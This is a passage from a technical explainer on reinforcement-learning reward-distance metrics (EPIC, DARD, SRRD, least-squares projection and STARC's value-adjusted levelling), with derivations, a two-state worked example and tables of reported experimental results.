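A projection is a linear map that gives the same result when applied twice as when applied once. EPIC's canonical form is a projection, but DARD's transformation is not, except in an environment where every state leads to the same distribution of next states. If the agent here always chose "switch", S' and S'' would both be uniform, and DARD's formula would reduce to EPIC's with uniform D_S.

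### Is the output still the same reward?

In an appendix to the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues attribute the problem to the last term, which depends on s and s' jointly. Potential shaping can only add a function of s' and subtract a function of s. In the example, matching DARD's change to x→x would require Φ(x) = 0.4375, and matching its change to y→y would require Φ(y) = 0.1875. Shaping with those potentials lowers the entry for x→y by 0.34375, but DARD lowers it by 0.53125, so the output is not a shaped copy of R. DARD's rule therefore maps the class to a point outside it, which means the rule is not a canonicalization.

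Skalse and colleagues say it is unclear whether a reward and its transformed version rank policies the same way, and in this example they don't. Relative to always staying, R gives switching an advantage of ½ from x and 0 from y. The transformed reward gives 13/32 and 1/32, so the vector of advantages points in a different direction. The policy that stays in x and switches in y ties with always staying for last place under R, but under the transformed reward it beats always staying. DARD's output is usable as an intermediate step in computing a distance, but it would mislead anyone who read it or trained an agent on it.

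They also question whether DARD might give the same output for two rewards that differ by more than shaping. This cannot happen in finite environments with γ below 1. If the transformation turns some reward Q into zero everywhere, rearranging the formula shows that Q equals a shaping term plus γ times an average of Q over S' and S''. The average of a shaping term is another shaping term, so substituting this expression for Q inside the average leaves shaping terms plus γ² times a further average of Q. Each repetition adds a shaping term and shrinks the remainder by another factor of γ, so in the limit Q is potential shaping. Because the transformation is linear, two rewards have the same output exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

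A more practical complaint is that impossible transitions still affect the DARD distance. Skalse and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent cycles through three states, s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₁, whichever of two actions it takes. Two rewards both give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, the first gives 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second does the opposite. Every policy scores 0 under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

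This counterexample depends on a version of DARD that draws the two states of each compared transition independently, and so compares the rewards directly on impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues took their transitions from the environment, and in the three-state cycle both transformed rewards are zero on those transitions.

That change does not remove the problem, however. In the two-state world, choosing to stay in x never leads to y, so adding a million to R's reward for that transition does not affect any policy's score. But when S' is x and the model reaches S'' = y by staying in y, the last term uses the altered entry, which lowers the transformed reward for the possible transition x→y by 187,500. If the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions, from uniform starting states and random actions, DARD puts R and the altered reward 0.96 apart, close to the maximum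 of 1.

Although DARD uses the dynamics, it does not treat redistributed rewards as equivalent either. Under the same coverage distribution, the DARD distance between R and the copy of R that rewards failed attempts to leave x is 0.86. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for DARD. The proof of EPIC's bound relies on canonical rewards that average zero, which DARD's canonical rewards don't necessarily do. Skalse and colleagues recommend their own metrics instead, which tracked worst-case regret more closely than DARD did in their experiments.

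### What DARD gains on learned rewards

The main support for DARD is experimental. Wulfe and colleagues tested it in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among randomly moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared the true reward with a shaped copy and four other rewards. One matched the shaped copy on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Two were networks fitted to the shaped copy by regression, one on ordinary transitions and the other on shuffled data that included impossible transitions. The fourth was a network trained on preferences between trajectories.

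The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, in thousandths, and the true return of policies trained on that reward. The distances were computed on coverage transitions from random actions. Policies trained on the true reward returned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
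|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression, ordinary data | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

The networks in the two regression rows had the same target and trained equally good policies. They differed only in whether their training data included impossible jumps, which explains why their EPIC distances in Bouncing Balls were so far apart, at 14.4 and 690.

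In Reacher, EPIC put the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. The difference in EPIC distance is only about one and a half standard errors over five runs, so EPIC did not clearly separate the two. DARD correctly put the regression reward closer, by nearly five standard errors. Its distances are still hard to interpret on their own. An increase from 49.7 to 63.5 came with a large drop in return, but just taking the coverage transitions from an expert raised the regression reward's distance from 49.7 to 184.

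Some design choices favoured DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues included squared distances between a transition's two states in the networks' inputs because these distances become extreme when balls teleport. In Reacher, they lengthened the time between states so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

DARD does badly when nearby transitions are almost identical, because it subtracts their rewards and much of what remains is the network's error. This happened in PointMaze, the maze from the EPIC experiments. For a regression reward there, DARD gave distances of 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, against 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. With steps five times as long, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. PointMaze was also an easy test for EPIC. The true reward doesn't depend on the next state, so the networks had learned to ignore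 the next state, and impossible ones did little damage.

Replacing the true transition model with a learned one usually changed the distances only slightly. The main exception was Reacher with expert data, where the regression reward's distance dropped from 184 to 143. The learned model overestimated how far the arm would move near the target, so fewer samples fell in the region where the rewards disagreed. Wulfe and colleagues warn of the same error in driving, where DARD may treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent if the model never predicts a collision and the comparison data contain none.

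### When the data have gaps

DARD assumes that one can evaluate the reward on any transition the transition model allows, but sometimes the only data available is a log of transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues call a shortage of recorded transitions "transition sparsity" and attribute it to limited sampling and to moves that the environment forbids.

A log can easily break EPIC's assumption that S and S' have the same distribution. The first state of an episode may never appear as a next state, and the last never appears as a starting state. EPIC then leaves the residue mentioned earlier, which is constant and so doesn't affect a correlation. If the proof that shaping cancels keeps the two distributions separate, the canonical form changes by

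γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s')) − (γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)) − γ(γE[Φ(S')] − E[Φ(S)]) = γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')].

Take the potential Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2. If every record starts in x and half of them end in y, the residue is ½·0 − ½·1 = −½.

Gaps do more damage because they leave a residue that varies between transitions. Suppose the log contains only a fraction u of the transitions EPIC needs from s' and a fraction v of those it needs from s, while the sums are still divided by the full number. Apart from a constant, the leftover shaping is

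γ(1 − u)Φ(s') − (1 − v)Φ(s) + (γ²u − γv)E[Φ(S')].

When u = v = 0, the original shaping returns in full. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states, a constant reward of 1 and random potentials with magnitudes up to 20. The canonical reward for one chosen transition should have been 0 in all 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

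Part of this error comes from the divisor, which in effect counts a missing reward as zero. Dividing by the number of recorded transitions instead generally improved the estimates. But each state's average then covers only the next states recorded for it, so the potentials of those next states no longer cancel.

### More terms for sparse data

Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which Nyanhongo and colleagues introduced in April 2025, adds terms to remove these leftovers. Let S₁ be the states that follow s', S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s, S₃ all the starting states in the data, and S₄ the states that follow S₃. The first version of the correction is

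R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄)].

Shaping R changes this by E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)]. To cancel the four potentials, SRRD takes the states S₅ that follow S₁ and the states S₆ that follow S₂, and adds

E[γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

The potential of each new term's starting state cancels one leftover potential. The potentials of S₅ and S₆ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel too. The last two terms pair states that the agent may not be able to travel between, so many of their rewards may be missing from the data. But some should be there, because S₃ includes all of S₂ and S₄ includes all of S₁.

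In the two-state world with uniform states and actions, SRRD turns R into (−0.1875, 0.625, 0.1875, 0), which is R shaped with Φ(x) = 0.375 and Φ(y) = 0. Unlike DARD's last term, each of SRRD's corrections depends on s alone, on s' alone or on neither. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and there are no terminal states, the corrections for s and s' use the same potential, and SRRD is a canonicalization for shaping. Otherwise the output may not be a shaped copy of the input. Nyanhongo and colleagues' regret bound also assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, which may not hold in a log of short episodes.

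The argument that SRRD handles gaps in the data better uses a "relative shaping error", which is the leftover shaping divided by the largest value the canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, this error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The theorem assumes that the two samples contain the same transitions and differ only by shaping, and that almost no rewards are missing for transitions where the second state really follows the first.

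The order of these bounds depends heavily on the divisor, which is Z times the number of terms that survive in the worst case (two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD). The leftover has the same bound of 2M for all three. Discounting gives a better reason to prefer SRRD. In the proof's worst case, the leftover is at most (1 + γ)M for EPIC, γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. At γ = 0.7, the value used in the sparsity experiments, these bounds are 1.7M, 1.19M and 0.83M, but SRRD's advantage disappears as γ approaches 1.

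The extra terms also make DARD and SRRD slower to compute than EPIC. With N_V transitions to correct and N_M samples for the averages, their computation time grows as N_V·N_M², compared with roughly N_V·N_M for EPIC.

### Results with SRRD

Nyanhongo and colleagues first compared rewards with their own shaped copies, so the correct distance was always zero. They used a 20×20 grid and a 20×20 version of Bouncing Balls, with shaping one to five times as large as the reward. As they collected more data, SRRD's distance fell towards zero fastest, followed by DARD's and then EPIC's. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data always covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation of the raw rewards. Adding random noise of up to five times the largest reward removed these differences, and no method beat the plain correlation.

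SRRD could beat the other methods and still be far from the correct distance. One test in a 15×15 grid compared two shaped samples of one learned reward, so the correct distance was again zero. SRRD gave between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the data, and about 0.58 even with every feasible transition included. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Uncorrelated rewards would be about 0.71 apart, so all three methods gave distances closer to that value than to zero.

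A second experiment used the distances to identify agents. Nyanhongo and colleagues obtained several reward functions for each agent, then used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict which agent each test reward came from, based on the closest labelled rewards. They tested seven domains, including StarCraft II, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, robot-arm demonstrations (Robomimic) and hospital records (MIMIC-IV). Each domain had one set of manual rewards, such as game scores, and three sets learned by inverse reinforcement learning, using maximum entropy, AIRL and PTIRL. The table gives the accuracy on the manual rewards, in per cent, and lists the learned rewards on which another method beat SRRD.

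| Domain | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD | Where SRRD did not win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 | – |
| Bouncing Balls | 46.5 | 47.3 | 52.0 | 55.2 | Maximum entropy: DARD 50.8, SRRD 49.9 |
| Drone combat | 67.1 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 73.9 | Maximum entropy: EPIC 77.7, SRRD 76.7 |
| StarCraft II | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 | AIRL: DARD 78.1, SRRD 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 66.4 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 73.5 | PTIRL: DARD 70.6, SRRD 70.2 |
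| Robomimic | 78.2 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 82.4 | – |
| MIMIC-IV | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 | PTIRL: EPIC 61.4, SRRD 60.9 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 comparisons and trailed by at most 1.1 points in the other five. Its largest lead was 13 points over DARD, on PTIRL rewards in drone combat. Nyanhongo and colleagues attribute the narrower margins on learned rewards to differences other than potential shaping, which none of the methods remove. The experiment tests whether rewards from the same agent end up close together, not whether a small distance means a small loss of return.

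Another way to handle gaps is to predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried this with linear regression. The regression generally helped all three methods when the reward was a polynomial in the features of the state and action. When the reward was sinusoidal or random, the predictions were poor and leaving the gaps alone worked better.

Without such an assumption about the reward's form, a log does not determine the missing values. A proof in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) relies on this fact. It constructs pairs of environments that differ only in the rewards for actions absent from the dataset. Both environments in a pair produce data with the same distribution, so no calculation on the data can distinguish them.

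## Projecting a reward away from all potential shaping

EPIC, DARD and SRRD remove shaping by subtracting averages, and some shaping remains when those averages don't cancel. Least squares is a more direct method that picks, from all the shaped versions of a reward, the one whose values have the smallest sum of squares.

### Shaping as a subspace

In the two-state world, R and its shaped copy do not depend on the action, so each is a vector with four entries. A potential of 1 on x alone produces the shaping vector (−½, −1, ½, 0), and a potential of 1 on y alone produces (0, ½, −1, −½). Every shaping term is a linear combination of these two vectors, so the shaping terms form a plane through the origin of a four-dimensional space, called the shaping subspace. The equivalence class of a reward under shaping is the parallel plane through that reward.

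Shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the difference between any two occupancy measures is orthogonal to every shaping vector. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) relies on this fact for rewards that depend on the state and action.

Any linear canonicalization for shaping must send the subspace of potential-shaping terms to zero. It must also leave its own outputs unchanged, since an output belongs to the same class as its input. It is therefore a projection, and these projections differ only in their image, the set of representatives they select. Skalse and colleagues call such rules "EPIC-like".

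### The least-squares choice

Give each transition a positive weight w(s,a,s') and choose the potential Φ that minimizes

Σ w(s,a,s') · [R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]².

Write R* for the reward in the brackets at the minimum. The potential of a state z enters the brackets with a factor of −1 for each transition out of z and γ for each transition into z. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ(z) to zero therefore gives

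Σ w·R* over transitions out of z = γ · Σ w·R* over transitions into z.

A transition from z to itself counts on both sides. To solve for Φ, write w(z,s) for the total weight of all transitions from z to s, and W_out(z) and W_in(z) for the total weight of the transitions out of z and into z. Substituting the definition of R* turns the condition into the normal equations, one for each state:

[W_out(z) + γ²W_in(z)]Φ(z) − γ Σ_s [w(z,s) + w(s,z)]Φ(s) = Σ_out w·R − γ Σ_in w·R.

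To see that R* is orthogonal to all shaping, take any other potential Ψ, multiply the condition at each state z by Ψ(z) and add up the results. This gives

Σ w(s,a,s') · R*(s,a,s') · [γΨ(s') − Ψ(s)] = 0,

so the weighted dot product of R* with every shaping term is zero. By Pythagoras, adding a shaping term F to R* raises the squared length by the squared length of F. R* is therefore the only shortest member of its class.

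In the two-state world, give each of the four entries a weight of 1. The normal equations for R = (0, 1, 0, 0) are

1.5Φ(x) − Φ(y) = 1 and 1.5Φ(y) − Φ(x) = −½,

with the solution Φ(x) = 0.8 and Φ(y) = 0.2. Shaping R with this potential gives R* = (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1). As a check, the rewards out of x add up to −0.1 and those into x add up to −0.2, which is twice as much, as the condition requires when γ = ½. For the shaped copy (0, 2, −2, −1), the solution is Φ(x) = 0.8 and Φ(y) = −1.8, which leads to the same R*.

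The squared length of R* is 0.30, compared with 1 for R, 9 for the shaped copy and 0.3125 for the EPIC form with uniform distributions. The EPIC form differs from R* by a shaping term whose potentials on x and y are 0.05 in size and opposite in sign. The squared length of that term is 0.0125, the difference between 0.3125 and 0.30.

### Oblique and orthogonal projections

EPIC and least squares each map a reward to the member of its equivalence class that lies in the method's image. EPIC is an oblique projection because its image, unlike that of least squares, is not orthogonal to the shaping subspace.

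The weights w play the same role as the state and action distributions in EPIC. The closest match to EPIC is the product weight D_S(s)·D_A(a)·D_S(s'), for which the normal equations have a closed-form solution. As before, m(s) is the average outgoing reward of s and M is the overall average. The new term n(s) is the average incoming reward of s.

| | EPIC | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|
| Condition at each state | average outgoing reward = 0 | outgoing reward = γ × incoming reward |
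| Rewards sent to zero | all shaping terms and nothing else | all shaping terms and nothing else |
| Potential, with product weights | m(s) + γM/(1 − γ) | [m(s) − γn(s) + 2γM/(1 − γ)] / (1 + γ²) |
| Representative of R, uniform weights | (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) |

Jenner and colleagues prove that orthogonal projection never moves two rewards further apart. The distance between two projected rewards is the shortest distance between their classes, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this distance to compare rewards. NPEC, a baseline in the EPIC experiments, used gradient descent to search for a nearest point. When only shaping is removed and squared distance is minimized, solving linear equations gives the nearest point exactly.

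EPIC's projection is oblique, so it can stretch distances, but only mildly. With product weights, the EPIC form of any reward is at most √(1 + γ²) times as long as the orthogonal form, which means at most 12% longer when γ = ½ and never more than 41% longer. The two forms also often give similar distances after rescaling. Under uniform weights, for example, the Pearson distance between R and the reward for any move is 0.23 with the EPIC forms and 0.21 with the orthogonal ones.

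In random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues found that distances based on EPIC's form and on the shortest form had the same correlation with regret, 0.778, when they used Euclidean length for both rescaling and comparison. Their random rewards made a tie likely. Apart from added shaping, the 4,096 entries of each reward were independent draws, and the two rules can disagree in only 31 dimensions, so the squared lengths of the two forms typically differ by less than 1%. The tie is therefore weak evidence about rewards with more structure.

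The shortest representative is not always the easiest to read. Take a reward of 1 for arriving in y from either state, (0, 1, 0, 1). EPIC subtracts the mean and returns (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which gives the same reward for every arrival in y. Orthogonal projection returns (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6), which gives three times as much reward for staying in y as for moving there. Squaring penalizes large entries, so least squares spreads the reward for a state over the arrival and the step after it, in the ratio 1 to γ. Minimizing absolute values instead tends to concentrate reward on fewer transitions, which is one reason to prefer it when people will read the result.

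### What the weights change

Weights do not have to be products. Jenner and colleagues sum only over possible transitions. If the agent starts in x or y with equal probability and chooses its action at random, x→x and y→y each have weight 3/8, and x→y and y→x each have weight 1/8. The table compares the result with those from two product weightings.

| Transition | Uniform product weights | Product weights, D_S(y) = 0.1 | Possible transitions only |
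|---|---|---|---|
| x→x | −0.4 | −0.112 | −0.25 |
| x→y | 0.3 | 0.668 | 0.5 |
| y→x | 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.25 |
| y→y | −0.1 | 0.108 | 0 |

All three columns are shaped versions of R. In the middle column, the entry for x→x is small because that transition has 81% of the weight, and rarer transitions have larger entries. Staying in y has a positive reward only in this column. As with EPIC, such details come from the weights, not the task.

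Unlike DARD, the version in the last column ignores the rewards for impossible transitions. The rule still gives R and its redistributed copy different representatives, and removing that difference requires a larger subspace that depends on the dynamics.

Least squares also removes shaping completely from a log of transitions, however many are missing, because a reward and its shaped copy on the same log differ only by a shaping term restricted to that log. But the fit can remove too much. An episode that never revisits a state has one more state than it has transitions, so any rewards along it equal the shaping term of some potential, and every reward projects to zero. The same happens in the two-state world if the log contains only x→y and y→x. A comparison therefore needs many more distinct transitions than states.

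### Gradient and divergence

Jenner and colleagues reach the same representative by building a version of vector calculus for decision processes. In ordinary calculus, the gradient of a potential describes how it changes from place to place, and the divergence of a field measures its net flow out of each point. Their discounted gradient is the shaping term itself:

(grad Φ)(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

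They then define the divergence so that it relates to the gradient as it does in calculus, through integration by parts: the dot product of R with grad Φ must equal minus the dot product of div R with Φ. With a weight ν(s) for each state, this gives

(div R)(s) = [Σ_out w·R − γ Σ_in w·R] / ν(s).

The divergence is zero everywhere exactly when the reward satisfies the least-squares condition. Each class therefore contains exactly one divergence-free reward, which is the orthogonal projection. The state weights ν change the size of the divergence but not where it is zero, so only the transition weights affect the representative.

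Applying the gradient and then the divergence gives a discounted Laplacian, and the normal equations are the counterpart of Poisson's equation in physics. These equations have a unique solution if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop, because a potential with zero gradient must satisfy Φ(s) = γᵏΦ(s) around a loop of k steps, and so must be zero. If some states are not on a loop, several potentials may solve the equations, but they all give the same representative.

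The calculus also yields the stronger version of the 1999 uniqueness theorem mentioned earlier. The result that shaping is safe is older, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to work by Porteus in 1975. The 1999 proof that no other addition is safe assumed that any transition might be possible. In a grid where only the placement of walls is uncertain, jumps across the grid are known to be impossible, so other additions might in principle have been safe there.

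Jenner and colleagues show that only potential shaping is safe for every reward when different actions can lead to different next states. If an added term F is safe for every reward, it is safe for the zero reward, under which all policies tie, so all policies must also tie under F. Consider two endless paths from the same state. Some permitted dynamics let the agent follow either path with certainty, though an action may have to be swapped for another that leads to the same state. The swap doesn't change the return under F, because a safe term cannot depend on the action. Both paths must therefore have the same return under F. We can then define the potential Φ(s) as minus the return under F of any path from s, and its shaping term is F.

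Suppose that in the two-state world someone knows only that "stay" works and that "switch" may lead to either state. The condition holds, so shaping is the only safe addition. This is consistent with what happened to the redistributed copy of R, which stopped agreeing with R once someone repaired the switch. With only one action, the condition could fail, and any addition would be safe because there would be only one policy.

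### Gauge fixing and its limits

Electromagnetism has a similar redundancy. Adding a gradient to the vector potential leaves the magnetic field unchanged, and physicists often choose one version of the potential by requiring zero divergence, a step called gauge fixing. The choice of a representative reward is also a convention, so sound conclusions rest on quantities that every version shares.

For rewards, one such quantity is the discounted curl, which Jenner and colleagues define as the difference between the discounted rewards of two two-step routes with the same start and end. Under R, staying at x for both steps gives 0 and going from x to y and back gives 1, so the curl is −1. Under the shaped copy, the routes give 0 and 2 − ½·2 = 1, so the curl is still −1. If any two transitions out of the same state can continue to a common next state, two rewards differ by shaping exactly when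 all their curls agree, so we can test for shaping without weights or a representative.

In mechanics, the function that generates a gauge transformation may depend on time. Applying the same idea to shaping gives a known generalization in which the potential changes from step to step.

Discounting breaks the analogy in several places. An ordinary gradient adds up to zero around any closed loop. With γ = 0.5, a shaping term with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 adds up to 0 along x→y→x but to −1.5 along y→x→y, which is the same loop started from y. The curl therefore has to compare routes of equal length. Adding a constant to a potential leaves an ordinary gradient unchanged, but here it shifts every reward, so the canonical form also fixes the overall level. "Divergence-free" no longer means that inflow equals outflow at each state, because discounting multiplies the inflow by γ. The analogy also fails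 in a way unrelated to discounting, since reversing a path through a physical field flips the sign of the total, but the reward for x→y need not be minus the reward for y→x.

### Computing the projection

The normal equations have one unknown per state. A general-purpose solver takes on the order of |S|³ operations, which is practical for thousands of states but not for millions. With product weights, the closed formula replaces the equations with averages of incoming and outgoing rewards, which take roughly twice as much computation as EPIC's averages. But like EPIC, it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions.

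*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related projection for rewards on state-action pairs and reports that finding the full projection matrix takes too much computation when there are many states. It outlines an alternative with learned potentials but does not implement it. Solving for Φ directly avoids storing the full matrix, though a very large state space still requires an approximation.

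The natural approximation is to represent Φ with a neural network and minimize the average squared shaped reward by gradient descent on sampled transitions. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, fit potentials this way with other loss functions. They use a table of potentials in grid worlds and mostly small networks in a task where a car must climb a hill. The method only has to evaluate the original reward, which can be a black box. Any potential the network learns gives a shaped version of the original reward, so a poor fit does not change the policy ordering. However, a poor fit leaves some shaping behind, so two equivalent rewards may end up a positive distance apart. The squared length of the leftover shaping equals the amount by which the average squared shaped reward exceeds its minimum.

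Standard value-learning code does not compute this projection. It makes the temporal-difference error of Φ, R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), average zero in each state. In the two-state world with an agent that always switches, it would find the value function (0.75, 0.25), which produces the EPIC form. Minimizing the squared error gives (0.8, 0.2) instead, because squaring also penalizes variation between the possible next states.

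Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, use a similar orthogonal decomposition to fit a potential network to temporal-difference errors from stored experience. Their gradient, however, is u(s') − γu(s), which discounts the current state's potential instead of the next state's. Subtracting such a term from a reward can change how that reward ranks policies, so their method would need to discount the next state's potential instead before it could canonicalize rewards.

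A discount factor close to 1 makes the fit harder. When γ = 0.99, raising the potential by 1 in every state changes each reward by only 0.01, so gradient descent adjusts the overall level of Φ very slowly. A simple fix is to subtract the shaped reward's weighted mean after fitting. Subtracting a constant is itself a form of shaping, and the exact projection always has a weighted mean of zero.

With infinitely many states, a shortest member may not exist, because a sequence of potentials that give ever shorter rewards need not converge. Jenner and colleagues show that one exists if transitions from a state to itself have enough weight, which would not be true of a robot in constant motion. A shortest member also exists whenever the current and next states have the same distribution under the weights. The shaping term is then at least 1 − γ times as long as its potential, so if the shaping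 terms converge, the potentials must converge too.

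## Using known dynamics: value-adjusted levelling and minimal forms in STARC

R and its redistributed copy rank all policies identically in the two-state world, but none of the rules so far gives them the same representative. A rule that does has to use the transition probabilities. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), which Skalse and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, is a family of reward distances that rely on such rules.

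### Three conditions on a canonicalization

In STARC, an equivalence class contains all rewards that differ by shaping, next-state redistribution or both. Skalse and colleagues call a map c from rewards to rewards a canonicalization if it meets three conditions:

- c is linear.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and redistribution.
- c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only by shaping and redistribution.

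EPIC's map is linear and stays within the class, but it fails the last condition because it gives R and the redistributed copy different outputs. Orthogonal projection that removes only shaping fails for the same reason. DARD's map is linear but fails the other two conditions, because it also gives redistributed rewards different outputs, and its output can rank policies differently from its input.

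Skalse and Abate describe a canonicalization as a quotient map for the subspace spanned by shaping and redistribution. It sends the whole subspace to zero and each parallel copy of the subspace to a single point in that copy. In the two-state world, the outputs fill the two dimensions that affect the ranking.

### Value-adjusted levelling

The simplest map that meets all three conditions is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It has four steps:

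1. Fix a policy π, without reference to the reward.
2. Compute its value function V^π under the reward R.
3. Shape R with V^π as the potential.
4. For each state and action, average the result over the possible next states.

As a formula,

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') − V^π(s)],

where S' follows the transition probabilities for s and a. The right-hand side doesn't contain s', so every next state of the same state and action receives the same reward. This is the "levelling" in the name.

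For the two-state example, let π choose "stay" or "switch" with equal probability. It then moves to the other state a quarter of the time, and the Bellman equations are

V(x) = ¼ + ⅜V(x) + ⅛V(y) and V(y) = ⅛V(x) + ⅜V(y),

with the solution V(x) = 5/12 and V(y) = 1/12. The table shows the remaining steps for the transitions that can happen.

| State and action | Next state | Probability | R | After shaping | After levelling |
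|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | x | 1 | 0 | −5/24 | −5/24 |
| x, switch | x | ½ | 0 | −5/24 | 5/24 |
| x, switch | y | ½ | 1 | 15/24 | 5/24 |
| y, stay | y | 1 | 0 | −1/24 | −1/24 |
| y, switch | x | ½ | 0 | 3/24 | 1/24 |
| y, switch | y | ½ | 0 | −1/24 | 1/24 |

To prove that equivalent rewards have the same levelled form, start with redistribution. It preserves the expected reward of every state and action, so it changes neither V^π nor the average in the formula. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s). Inside the expectation, the shaped reward therefore gives

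R(s,a,S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) + γ[V^π(S') − Φ(S')] − [V^π(s) − Φ(s)] = R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') − V^π(s),

which is the expression for the original reward.

Conversely, the output belongs to the same class as the input, because step 3 is shaping and step 4 is redistribution. Two rewards with the same output are both equivalent to that output, and so to each other. The map is also linear, because V^π(s) is a sum of rewards weighted by π's occupancy measure from s, and that measure does not depend on the reward.

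The levelled reward is the advantage function of π. The expected value of R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') is the expected return from taking action a once and then following π, and the formula subtracts V^π(s) from this. In the example, switching in y has a positive entry even though R gives nothing for leaving y, because switching leads to x, where the random policy earns more.

In every state, advantages average to zero over π's own choices, so π has an expected return of zero under the reward levelled with its own values. EPIC's representative has a similar property, but its values come from an imagined environment, whereas VAL takes them from the real one.

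VAL therefore needs the reward only for transitions that can happen. The extra million for reaching y by staying in x, which distorted the DARD distance, has no effect on the levelled form.

### Choosing the policy

Any policy gives a valid canonicalization, but different policies select different representatives:

| Fixed policy | x, stay | x, switch | y, stay | y, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
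| Always stay | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or switch at random | −5/24 | 5/24 | −1/24 | 1/24 |
| Always switch | −3/8 | 0 | −1/8 | 0 |

All three rows are equivalent to R. Each entry measures an action relative to the policy, which serves as the zero point. Skalse and colleagues used the uniformly random policy in their experiments because its values are easy to estimate and it explores without an added exploration method.

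Using the same policy for every reward matters more. Levelling R with the random policy and its shaped copy with the policy that always stays gives two different rows of the table, even though the two rewards are equivalent. This could easily happen to someone who trains an agent on each reward and levels with the resulting policy, since training on equivalent rewards can produce different policies.

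Using the optimal value function V* avoids that problem. As with V^π, shaping lowers V* by Φ and redistribution doesn't change it, so the resulting map is invariant and stays within the class. But the map isn't linear, because the optimal policy changes with the reward. For R, the optimal policy always switches, and the map gives the last row of the table, (−3/8, 0, −1/8, 0). For −R, the optimal policy is to stay in x, V* is zero everywhere, and the map gives (0, −½, 0, 0). A linear map would give the negative of the result for R, (3/8, 0, 1/8, 0).

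This distorts distances because the representatives of R and −R are at right angles, so two rewards with exactly opposite preferences look unrelated rather than opposed. With a fixed policy, the levelled form of −R is always the negative of the levelled form of R. Skalse and colleagues' regret bounds also require the representatives to form a vector space, and those from V* do not form one.

To remove both shaping and redistribution, VAL has to use the same transition probabilities for the values and the averages. Skalse and colleagues remark that the values can come from an entirely distinct environment, but this is true only for removing shaping. Suppose the values come from a world where "switch" always works, and π always switches. R then has values 4/3 and 2/3, and its output for switching in x is −⅓. The redistributed copy gets no reward in that world, so its values are zero and its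 output for the same action is ½. Averaging over the real next states before computing the values doesn't help, because shaping then no longer cancels.

### The shortest equivalent reward

The policy in VAL is arbitrary. One alternative is to extend the least-squares approach to STARC's larger classes of equivalent rewards and pick the shortest reward in each. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization c minimal for a norm n (a measure of a reward's length) if n(c(R)) ≤ n(R') for every R' equivalent to R.

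For any weighted Euclidean length (a weighted L₂ norm), exactly one minimal canonicalization exists. To prove this, let Y be the space of all rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from the zero reward. Let X be the space of rewards orthogonal to everything in Y, using the dot product with the same weights. Every reward splits in exactly one way into

R = R_X + R_Y,

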